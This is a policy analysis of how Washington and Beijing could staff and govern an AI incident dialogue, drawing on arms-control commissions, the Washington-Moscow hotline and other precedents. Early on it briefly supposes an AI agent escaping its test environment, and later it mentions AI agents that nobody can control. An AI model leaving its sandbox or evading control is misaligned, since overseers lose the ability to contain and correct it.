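The model statement gives the work to the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier because they already lead the talks. Leaders starting from scratch might choose other people, and Trump and Xi could still replace or reinforce the current pair.

### What the job requires

A counterpart needs direct access to the leader, because the official may have to get a decision within hours during an incident, and at other times the other government has to believe that the official speaks for the president. The counterpart also needs enough authority to get cooperation from the agencies that deal with AI, including regulators, intelligence services and the armed forces. Nobody below the two presidents has authority over all of them, so the practical test is whether agencies do what the official asks even when they would rather not.

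Each counterpart needs time to read the reports, argue over definitions and attend rehearsals, and a cabinet minister can spare at most a few days a year for this. The counterpart also needs technical staff who can tell whether an AI agent that has left its test environment is a nuisance or a danger.

Rank matters because officials hesitate to make commitments to someone who can't make them in return. Both officials should also be likely to stay in post for a year or two, since a new arrival has to learn the subject and earn the other side's trust. These requirements conflict because the people closest to a president are usually the busiest, and those who understand AI models rarely meet the president.

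### Who holds AI in Washington

Scott Bessent got the AI dialogue because he already handled China. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior official calling him and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer "the point guys on China". Bessent says he set up the dialogue at Trump's direction, Sputnik reported. The Treasury also does some AI work. Under a June 2026 order, it leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the release of patches, according to SOFX. It was also involved in November's chip restrictions.

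Bessent can therefore decide much of what the United States proposes to China, and he can impose financial sanctions. But he has no general power to require a laboratory to report an accident, and the armed forces don't answer to him.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice-president and the defence secretary among the members. The force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks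 and the government's role, so its deadline is in February 2027.

The force could supply the information for an American warning. It has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and one of its committees works on reporting and response (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). But it has yet to advise whether the law should require such reports. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House. Clayton can press companies and make recommendations, but he probably can't compel them to act.

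Clayton would be an awkward counterpart for a Chinese official. He has the access, and Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Washington's early verdict on him was mostly positive. But he has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), and he only took over the intelligence job in August. Beijing would be reluctant to describe a failed Chinese model to the head of American intelligence. His nearest equivalent in Beijing would be the minister of state security, whose officers the United States accuses of hacking its companies.

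The Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can decide how to run a test but not whether a company releases the model. The June order gave the National Security Agency the separate job of classified benchmarking of models for national security risks. Commerce also has the final say on which companies go on the trade blacklist, according to a headline beside 張's article *APEC｜貝森特：中美元首達共識*. In November Bessent publicly blamed the department for leaving one chip company off that list. China's counterpart in the AI talks therefore has only partial control over the chip policy that China most wants to change.

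The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, drafts and coordinates policy but doesn't command the other agencies. A January 2025 order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave the science adviser a leading part in writing Trump's AI Action Plan. The State Department can negotiate diplomatic texts and instruct embassies.

The Defense Department is responsible for military uses of AI. In June, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. Bessent announced the supposed Shenzhen understanding on military AI, but the Pentagon would have to write it into its rules.

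### Who holds AI in Beijing

Bessent's counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, and has led China's trade talks with the Trump administration since they began in 2025. But other officials handle most AI matters. Xi sent another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to represent him at the Paris AI summit.

| Body | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
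|---|---|---|
| Vice-Premier He Lifeng | China's offers in the trade and AI talks, within limits that Xi sets | Military policy, and probably the daily work of AI regulators |
| Foreign Ministry | Diplomatic wording and positions at the UN, with the leadership's approval | What companies and the armed forces do |
| Cyberspace Administration | Which chatbots may serve the public, what developers must file, how companies report cyber incidents | Foreign policy and military systems |
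| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial support, technical standards, telecoms rules | Diplomatic commitments |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State research programmes and research ethics rules | Most commercial releases |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Its members' joint research and foreign exchanges | Anything that binds the government or a company |

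The association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, so its scientists can discuss a test in detail but can't promise that a ministry will act on the result.

The industry ministry knows the companies well but also has the job of promoting them. At a recent conference, one of its directors promised further support for chips and algorithms and said China had more than 6,600 AI businesses, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. The Cyberspace Administration has stronger powers over developers, but it is also the country's internet censor, which would make some American officials uneasy.

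Foreign Minister Wang Yi is involved in military AI policy. He and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the UN, the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported. But the Chinese armed forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and no body in the table can speak for the armed forces.

### Four kinds of pair

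Finance or trade chiefs, the current counterparts, are senior and used to bargaining with each other, but AI is a sideline for them. Bessent, for example, also leads economic pressure on Iran, and he told CNBC in November that he was living on a military base because of Iranian threats.

National security advisers are better placed for anything that involves weapons or spies, because they coordinate the agencies that would otherwise disagree. Jake Sullivan, Biden's adviser, used his meetings with Wang Yi to prepare the Geneva AI talks of 2024. But China has no exact equivalent of the post. Wang is both foreign minister and the party's most senior diplomat, and he doesn't supervise China's AI regulators. The American post also changes hands often. Trump had four national security advisers in his first term, and in May 2025 he gave the job to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state.

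A special envoy can work on a single subject full time, and two leaders can create matching posts. But the envoy has to rely on the president's authority, since other agencies have no obligation to cooperate with an envoy. Since December 2021, American law has also generally required the Senate to confirm special envoys who exercise significant authority, and confirmation could take months. A president can avoid this by appointing a White House adviser instead.

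Heads of technical bodies would have the most useful conversations about what went wrong in a model, but they would have the least power to do anything about it. CAISI and the Chinese association are also poorly matched, because CAISI is a government office and the association is a network of institutions.

### AI inside the trade talks

In May the trade talks seemed an unlikely place to discuss AI. Liu, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the new trade boards a "management device" for less sensitive goods that left AI, chips and Taiwan "outside the room". By September the wider trade consultations covered AI, though the boards still did not.

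The best argument for this arrangement is that the channel already works. The September meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, and in July Bessent, Greer and He talked by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A new pair would have spent those months on introductions. Both governments also want things from the trade talks that they would put at risk by walking out over AI. The boards, for instance, are supposed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, The Straits Times reported.

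Bessent also has a personal stake in the result. In September he presented the alert system as a source of transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Curi and Caputo's sources say AI companies and critical infrastructure operators trust him, which should help when he needs a company to disclose an accident.

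The case against using trade negotiators is that they expect something in return for what they give. The agenda in New York included rare earths, the tariff truce and China's controls on fentanyl ingredients, according to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026). A senior American official complained that week about China's slow deliveries of critical minerals. One side could easily treat a working telephone line as a concession and withhold it until the minerals arrive, and warnings that depend on such bargains lose most of their value.

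Trade officials may also steer the discussion toward commerce. Bessent said before the meeting that he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" and to discuss models that anyone can download, which Chinese companies sell to American customers by competing on price. Those are reasonable trade topics, but discussing them leaves less time for the incident channel.

The trade channel was a good place to start because it produced a meeting and an agreement within days, but it is poorly suited to the technical work in the long term. The two leads could remain responsible for AI risk and let their specialists meet on a separate schedule, so that a test call isn't canceled because of a tariff dispute.

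### Kerry and Xie on climate

The climate channel between John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua is the best recent test of special envoys. Biden appointed Kerry, a former secretary of state, as his climate envoy and gave him a seat on the National Security Council. Xie had led Chinese climate diplomacy for more than a decade and came out of semi-retirement to resume the role. The two had dealt with each other before the 2015 Paris Agreement. By Xie's account, they held about 30 meetings in 2021, mostly by video, more than any two cabinet ministers could have held on one subject.

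On 10 November 2021, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow, they issued a joint declaration that surprised most of the other delegations. It set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s, and China said it would draw up a national plan on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The channel still depended on the wider relationship. Wang Yi had warned Kerry that September that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis in a desert, and in August 2022 China broke off the climate talks because of a dispute over Taiwan.

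Kerry and Xie resumed their talks after Biden and Xi met that November. China published its methane plan in November 2023, but the plan set no numerical target for cutting emissions. A week later the two governments released the Sunnylands statement, which the envoys had negotiated in California. In it they agreed to start the Glasgow working group, which they had announced two years earlier. They also said their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. China's target, which Xi announced in September 2025, does cover all of them, although most countries had endorsed the same idea at the UN by then.

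Kerry and Xie both left within months of Sunnylands. The channel continued under their successors, John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, who chaired the working group together in Washington in May 2024. It ended with the Biden administration, because Trump rejected the whole subject of climate change when he returned to office. Kerry and Xie show that envoys with time and stature can get a lot of drafting done. An envoy without Kerry's reputation would probably have struggled to get the same hearing in either capital.

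### Gore and Chernomyrdin

In April 1993 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin created a commission under US Vice-President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. It began with space and energy and grew to eight committees, which also covered business, defence conversion, health, the environment, science and farming. American cabinet secretaries and agency heads led the committees with their Russian counterparts. Gore and Chernomyrdin met about twice a year, and each meeting was a deadline for the agencies to have something ready to sign.

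The commission helped bring Russia into the International Space Station. In June 1994 Gore and Chernomyrdin signed an agreement to shut Russia's last reactors producing plutonium for weapons by 2000. But those reactors also heated nearby cities, and Russia didn't close the last one until 2010. The committees could prepare an agreement in a year, but the engineering took far longer.

The two men's political influence helped the commission but also made it vulnerable. In 1995 they reached a confidential understanding that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would complete existing ones by the end of 1999, but deliveries continued past the deadline. When the text leaked in 2000, members of Congress complained that the administration had kept it from them, and Russia withdrew from the understanding.

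Yeltsin dismissed Chernomyrdin in March 1998, less than two weeks after the commission's tenth session. Gore continued the meetings with Chernomyrdin's successors, but they were never as regular again. One successor, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington in March 1999 when he learned that NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia, and he turned his plane around over the Atlantic. President George W. Bush let the commission lapse in 2001.

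An AI mechanism could copy the committees, which gave specialists in each government a counterpart in the other and a deadline. It should not rely on private promises between two principals for anything important, because a successor may not know about them or feel bound by them.

### The sherpas

Each leader in the G7 and the G20 has a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the summits. Sherpas meet several times during the year, circulate drafts and settle most of the text before the leaders arrive. G7 sherpas have deputies for foreign affairs and finance. The system depends on sherpas being able to ask their leaders directly whether a phrase is acceptable.

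A short passage in a leaders' statement can take a lot of work. India's sherpa for the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, Amitabh Kant, said that the paragraphs on the war in Ukraine had taken 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts. The leaders adopted them, even though the G20 includes both Russia and its Western critics.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and someone could have carried an AI text from one meeting to the next, as sherpas do. But sherpas are much better at producing texts than at getting ministries to implement them, and after each summit a new country takes the chair and brings its own priorities. The sherpa model therefore suits the leaders' statement but is weak for an incident channel, which has to work even when no summit is near.

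### Scoring the choices

The table scores each kind of pair on each quality from 0 (lacks it) to 2 (has it) under the conditions of December 2026. The scores are judgements, and each pair gets the score of its weaker side. The last column combines the current political leads with full-time technical deputies.

| Criterion | Trade chiefs | Security advisers | Special envoys | Technical heads | Trade chiefs with deputies |
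|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the leader | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Authority over agencies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time for the task | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching rank | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Likely to stay in post | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The first four totals are nearly equal, and a single point shouldn't decide who is appointed as envoy. Adding up the scores also lets an envoy's free time offset a lack of authority over the agencies that hold the information, which it can't do in practice. The pattern of scores is more useful because it shows that trade chiefs and technical heads are each strong where the other is weak, so pairing them covers most of the gaps.

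Bessent and He would remain the political leads, arranging access, settling disputes between agencies and referring the few questions that need a president's decision. An American deputy could come from CAISI and sit on the reporting committee of Clayton's task force, so that the person who has to warn Beijing receives news from the laboratories. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed publicly with Bessent over chip policy, so Trump would probably have to order the arrangement himself. The Chinese deputy could come from the Cyberspace Administration, which can make companies answer questions, with scientists from the association as advisers.

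Turnover is still a risk. He Lifeng is 71, and the Communist Party will choose a new leadership at its congress in autumn 2027. Bessent keeps his job only as long as Trump wants him to. Appointing career officials as their deputies would give each man's successor someone who remembers what the two sides agreed.

The other gap is that neither lead can commit his country's military, so a promise about weapons would need a separate pair of defence officials. For everything else, the score of 10 depends on the deputies being able to decide routine matters themselves. If they have to ask Bessent and He before every exchange, the two leads will have no more time for AI than they have now.

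## Writing the mandate and the working rules

If Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue while technical deputies do most of the work, the deputies need a written mandate that defines which routine matters they can settle. The public record of the dialogue doesn't include such a definition. China's Commerce Ministry (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, confirmed the two men as leads but did not mention what they may decide or who may call a meeting.

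### What a mandate must settle

| Question | Main options | Suggested choice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A broad subject, or a short list of tasks with exclusions | A short list, leaving trade, chips and military operations to others |
| Power | Discuss, recommend or decide | Decide working details, recommend the rest |
| Meetings | On request, or on fixed dates with a right to call special sessions | Fixed dates, and special sessions within days |
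| Agenda | Both sides approve each item, or either may add one | Either may add any item within scope |
| Working groups | Leaders create them, or counterparts do | Counterparts do, with an end date for each group |
| Secretariat | Joint staff, or an office in each government | An office in each government |
| Confidentiality | Open, private, or private with a public notice | Private, with a short notice after each meeting |
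| Reporting to leaders | When they ask, or by a fixed date | By a fixed date, in writing |
| Duration | A fixed term, or open-ended with reviews | Open-ended for the counterparts, fixed for working groups |

Scope is the hardest of these to agree on. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested covering AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left out chip export controls. This exclusion means the Americans don't have to defend the controls at every session, but it also keeps China's main complaint off the agenda. Chinese officials may accept this if they can raise chips in the trade talks, which have the same two leads.

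Military operations can stay with the groups that already handle them. Defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The AI mandate should still specify who takes a case that could belong to either the AI mechanism or a military group, or each may wait for the other to act.

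Domestic agencies would resist a body that could decide anything. A workable compromise is to let the counterparts decide whatever needs no new law and have them send the rest to the presidents as recommendations.

A joint secretariat would keep shared records, so new officials would know what their predecessors had agreed. But the two governments would first have to settle its staff, budget and location, and their intelligence agencies would distrust it. An office in each capital is cheaper and quicker to set up. Confidentiality needs more thought. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, but the US-Soviet experience shows that privacy also has drawbacks.

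### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each country checked the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites, and satellite pictures often leave doubt about what a building is for. The two governments therefore promised in Article XIII to establish a Standing Consultative Commission. Its members could raise questions about compliance, volunteer information, agree on how to dismantle equipment and consider changes to the treaty.

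The US and Soviet governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission with a *Memorandum of Understanding* of six short articles, signed in Geneva on 21 December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commissioners had to meet at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session on reasonable notice. The commission was responsible for the ABM Treaty and two other agreements, one of which was meant to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war.

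The commissioners wrote only nine working rules for themselves and approved them in a protocol of the Standing Consultative Commission (1973) on 30 May, a year after the treaty. Under the regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission, they took turns in the chair, wrote to each other between sessions, and invited experts and formed working groups as needed. When possible, each told the other in advance what he wanted to discuss, but either could raise any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting, so neither side could keep an awkward question off the agenda. The proceedings were private, and both commissioners had to consent before any part was published.

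These modest rules worked well for about ten years. In 1974 the commissioners agreed on detailed procedures for dismantling old weapons. They also dealt with complaints from both sides, several of which the State Department described to Congress in 1978. American satellites had found new silos of an unusual design in Soviet missile fields that would have broken the 1972 limits if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch control posts, and after further observation the Americans agreed. The Americans also suspected that the Soviets were testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. The Soviets denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

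Privacy helped in such cases because a government could change what it was doing without admitting a violation. This may help explain why the suspicious radar activity stopped while Soviet officials were still denying it.

The commission's major failure began in the summer of 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The United States asked for a special session in August, but the Soviet Union put the matter off until the regular session that autumn, despite the clause providing for extra sessions. Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar was for tracking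 objects in space. In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised to dismantle it, and the next month he told the Soviet parliament that it had violated the treaty.

The earlier complaints were about things a government could easily explain or change. But Soviet leaders had approved this radar themselves, and had chosen an illegal site because a legal one farther north would have cost much more. No commissioner could have answered honestly without contradicting them. The politics had also changed. The Reagan administration wanted to build its own missile defences and publicly accused Moscow of violations from January 1984, and some of its officials thought the commission merely hid Soviet cheating. Because the proceedings were private, the commission's defenders had little evidence they could present in reply.

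A deadline for referring an unsettled question to the leaders would have prevented the commissioners from repeating the same positions for six years, though better working rules would probably not have stopped the radar.

### The commission under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set up a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It also had a commissioner from each side, kept its discussions private and normally held at least two sessions a year. After each session, the State Department usually published a short notice with the dates and a general description of the subject, so outsiders could see that the commission was still meeting.

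The commissioners had much better information than their predecessors. The two countries exchanged data on their forces every six months, notified each other of changes and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. A commissioner with a question could start from figures the other side had supplied, rather than relying only on satellite pictures. AI counterparts will have no such common record unless they create one, so they should at least keep matching minutes and an agreed list of the warnings each side has sent.

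The commission could also agree on changes to the treaty's protocol without going through the amendment procedure, as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Technical deputies on AI need a similar power because their definitions will go out of date faster than those for missiles. From 2018, however, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some submarine launchers and bombers incapable of carrying nuclear weapons, and the commission had not settled the dispute when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

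### The Board of Trade and the AI dialogue

The US-China Board of Trade shows how quickly officials can turn a leaders' agreement into a working body. Its history overlaps with that of the AI dialogue.

| 2026 | Board of Trade | AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| May | The presidents agree to create it | China says the presidents have agreed to hold talks |
| June | Washington asks the public about its scope and operation | No known equivalent |
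| September | Officials agree on working rules and product lists | Bessent and He hold the first session and agree on an incident channel |
| 13 November | First formal meeting, by video | Incident channel not yet working, as of 16 November |
| 23–24 November | Farm working group meets in Beijing | No public confirmation of a second session |

American officials had begun preparing the Board before the Beijing summit. Bessent and Greer went to Paris to meet He on 15 and 16 March, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer to Travel to France* (2026). Afterwards Greer spoke of a mechanism "almost like what we might call a US-China Board of Trade", The Edge Singapore reported. In April he was promoting it as a way to work out which non-sensitive goods the two countries should trade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Greer Stresses China Trade Over Investment Before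 Trump-Xi Meet* (2026).

Even so, little was on paper when the presidents agreed to the Board. According to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026), China's foreign minister said that working-level teams still had to discuss the details. Evenett (2026), in *The Missing Deliverable*, knew of no public document that defined the Board's remit or operating procedures, and found that even the figure of $30 billion in goods was unclear.

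Officials then worked out the missing details. On 2 June the trade office asked for public comments on how the Board should work and which products it should cover (USTR, 2026). According to *A Rare Opportunity* (2026), by the American law firm Skadden, the office's notice defined non-sensitive products as those that raise few, if any, problems for economic and national security or supply chains. In September the two teams agreed on the Board's working rules, a separate document on the tariff framework, and lists of products, as reported in China Review News's *商務部公佈中美貿易理事會和對等降稅框架* (2026). They also created the farm working group, which the Chinese Commerce Ministry and Greer's office lead jointly, and gave it until the end of the year to meet.

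The Board formally began operating in late September, according to Anews. It first met seven weeks later, and Bessent, Greer and He held a video call the week before the meeting, according to UA.News' *US and China hold first meeting of Trade Council*. The farm group met ten days after the Board did, more than a month before its deadline. The whole process took about six months from the leaders' agreement.

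The AI dialogue held its first session almost eight weeks before the Board did, but it fell behind on working rules. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the incident mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November and that contact had relied largely on senior officials talking directly. That leaves the two countries without a reliable line if the officials are asleep, travelling or out of office.

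Neither government has explained the difference. The most likely reason is that the Board had a narrow task with a visible product. Trade officials negotiate lists of goods like toys, microwave ovens and maize for a living. There is no comparable list of AI incidents, and neither government has a long-established office for exchanging warnings about them with the other. The June consultation also made American officials define their terms before they had to settle them with China.

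Politics probably mattered too. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want early results to build trust. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to VOA, that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Disagreements inside one government can also delay a text. The Korea Times relayed a report that a US-China military memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly amid differing views in Washington. An AI mandate would need approval from at least as many agencies.

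The Board moved quickly, but its first meeting produced no announced agreement and the tariff cuts were still not final, according to Reuters' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). China insisted that Washington put the cuts into effect before China would buy more American farm goods. The working rules got officials into a meeting on time, but the bargain itself still depended on the two governments.

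### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders gave a new body an even narrower task when they met in Paris in July 1989. They were worried about drug traffickers moving money through banks, so their economic declaration called for a Financial Action Task Force to assess what governments had already done and consider further measures. They made France responsible for calling the first meeting and set an April 1990 deadline for the report.

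The task force had 16 members: the G7 countries, eight other countries and the European Commission. More than 130 experts from ministries, police forces and bank regulators worked in three groups, covering laundering methods, legal questions and cooperation between authorities. By the deadline they had forty recommendations ready, including that governments make it a crime to launder drug money and require banks to identify their customers.

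The deadline helped, but the members also had earlier texts to work from. Governments had concluded a UN convention on drug trafficking in December 1988, and bank supervisors had issued principles on money laundering the same month. Most members were close partners, and the recommendations weren't legally binding. American and Chinese officials have less shared material and trust each other much less. They could not write forty useful recommendations on AI in nine months, but they could probably write one page on which incidents require a warning.

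The leaders extended the task force after it delivered its report, and its members kept renewing it for fixed terms until 2019, when ministers made it permanent. A fixed term suits a body that has to produce a report, because the members must show results to get it renewed. It is riskier for a warning line between rivals, since a government could end the line during a quarrel simply by not renewing it.

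### A model mandate

This illustrative text assumes that the presidents issue it along with the model statement. It uses "SI" in the same sense.

> The Presidents of the United States and China give these instructions to their political leads and technical deputies on SI risk.
>
> 1. **Scope.** They will reduce the risk that SI accidents, or misuse of SI by criminals or terrorists, harm either country or cause a misunderstanding between them. They will not negotiate on trade, technology controls or military operations. If a case may also belong to a military channel, they will take it first.
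>
> 2. **Authority.** The deputies may decide on contacts, forms and tests. The leads may approve any other arrangement that needs no new law, and will refer everything else to the Presidents with a recommendation.
>
> 3. **Meetings.** The leads will meet twice a year and the deputies every month, on dates fixed a year ahead. Either deputy may call a special video meeting, to be held within 48 hours.
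>
> 4. **Agenda.** Either side may raise any matter within scope. A question that the deputies have not settled in 30 days goes to the leads, and after another 30 days to the Presidents.
>
> 5. **Staff.** Each government will keep a permanent office for this work and pay its own costs. The deputies may create working groups for up to one year and will keep matching records in both languages.
>
> 6. **Confidentiality.** Discussions are private. After each meeting, both governments will publish its date, the offices that took part and any completed tasks. Each may brief its legislature in confidence.
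>
> 7. **Tasks.** These deadlines run from the date of this mandate. Earlier dates in the leaders' statement still apply.
>
>    - Within 30 days: appoint the deputies, exchange 24-hour contacts and hold the deputies' first meeting.
>    - Within 90 days: agree which incidents require a warning and what a warning contains, and announce a test of the line.
>    - Within 180 days: rehearse the response to an invented incident, correct the arrangements and report to the Presidents in writing.
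>
> 8. **Duration.** This mandate continues until either President ends it with 90 days' notice. The Presidents will review it every two years.

The 30-day tasks come first because they require names and telephone numbers but no agreement about AI. A serious incident could also happen before officials have defined what counts as one, and a deputy who knows whom to call can still use their judgement. If one government hasn't appointed anybody after a month, the other government will know early that the problem is political.

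Agreeing on which incidents require a warning takes longer because each government has to consult its own agencies and companies. If the presidents issued the mandate in mid-December 2026, the 90-day deadline would fall in mid-March. Clayton's task force is due to report in February, so American officials should know before the deadline whether it favors requiring laboratories to report accidents. A much later deadline would make it easier for each agency to reopen the definition. The test belongs at the same stage so that officials can confirm the line works before anyone relies on it.

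A rehearsal is useful only after the two sides have agreed on what should trigger a warning, because it tests whether officials in both capitals apply that definition the same way. They probably won't at first. A mid-June deadline leaves time to correct the definition and gives the presidents a written report more than three months before the review date in the model statement.

Beijing may resist the 60-day route to the presidents, because Xi's staff would not want foreign officials to decide what reaches his desk. The negotiators could instead let each lead inform his own president separately. The right to call a special meeting also works only if the other side is willing to attend, as the Americans found in August 1983. The monthly meetings offer some protection, because a deputy who avoids a special session would face the same question within weeks. If he stayed away then too, there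 would be no public notice for that month.

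## What hotlines and notification centres have done in practice

The model mandate would give the deputies 30 days to exchange contacts and 90 to test a line. Governments have run lines like this since 1963, mainly of three kinds. A leader-to-leader hotline carries occasional messages between presidents or prime ministers. A military line connects defence ministries or commanders. A notification centre has staff on duty day and night who exchange routine notices in fixed formats and can also send urgent ones. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could take any of these forms, which have very different track records.

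### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders wrote to each other mainly through their embassies. A letter that Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy on 26 October took more than eight hours to arrive. Two days later Khrushchev had his offer to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio, partly to save time.

The following June, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva. In the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, each government promises to keep the link working continuously and to promptly deliver the other leader's messages to its own leader.

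The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried telegraph messages, not voice. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so each leader's own words arrived. Each government supplied the other with four sets of telegraph equipment in the supplier's alphabet and enough spare parts for a year. A radio circuit was the backup for the cable. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, where staff translated incoming messages and passed them to the White House.

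Written messages were slower than speech but safer, because a leader who reads a message can check the translation and ask advisers before answering, and an interpreter's slip or an angry voice can't make things worse. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, quote the early reasoning that a telegraph would "allow time to carefully read and then respond".

The United States wanted to keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*. The operators therefore had little real traffic. They kept the equipment working by sending hourly test messages, often passages from literature.

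The leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet forces nearby might have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day.

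Leaders sometimes sent crucial messages by other routes. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* says the hotline also played a role in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. But the most dangerous message of that war, Leonid Brezhnev's warning that he might send troops to the region unilaterally, reached Washington through the Soviet ambassador. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied promptly, and Carter publicly called the reply untrue.

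The two governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and a facsimile machine under a 1984 agreement. Since 2008, the line has run on a computer network with email. Negotiators from the strategic arms talks worked out the 1971 agreement, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The *Annex to Agreement on Measures to Improve the U.S.A.-USSR Direct Communications Link* kept the old circuits in service until the new ones worked and both countries' technical agencies agreed to retire the old ones. The agencies could settle such details without asking their leaders, much as the deputies could under the model mandate.

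### The risk reduction centres

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to build, are the best-documented notification centres. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Before a missile test, for example, an officer in one capital fills in a notice in a format that negotiators have already agreed and sends it over a secure link. The officer on duty in the other capital translates it and distributes it to the agencies that need it, and ministers don't have to approve each exchange.

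The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day and written procedures for handling notices. By treaty, an officer qualified in Russian must always be on duty.

*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts that the working group of US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed in 1983 that the centres also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role. This probably helped the centres last, because their staff never had to argue about policy.

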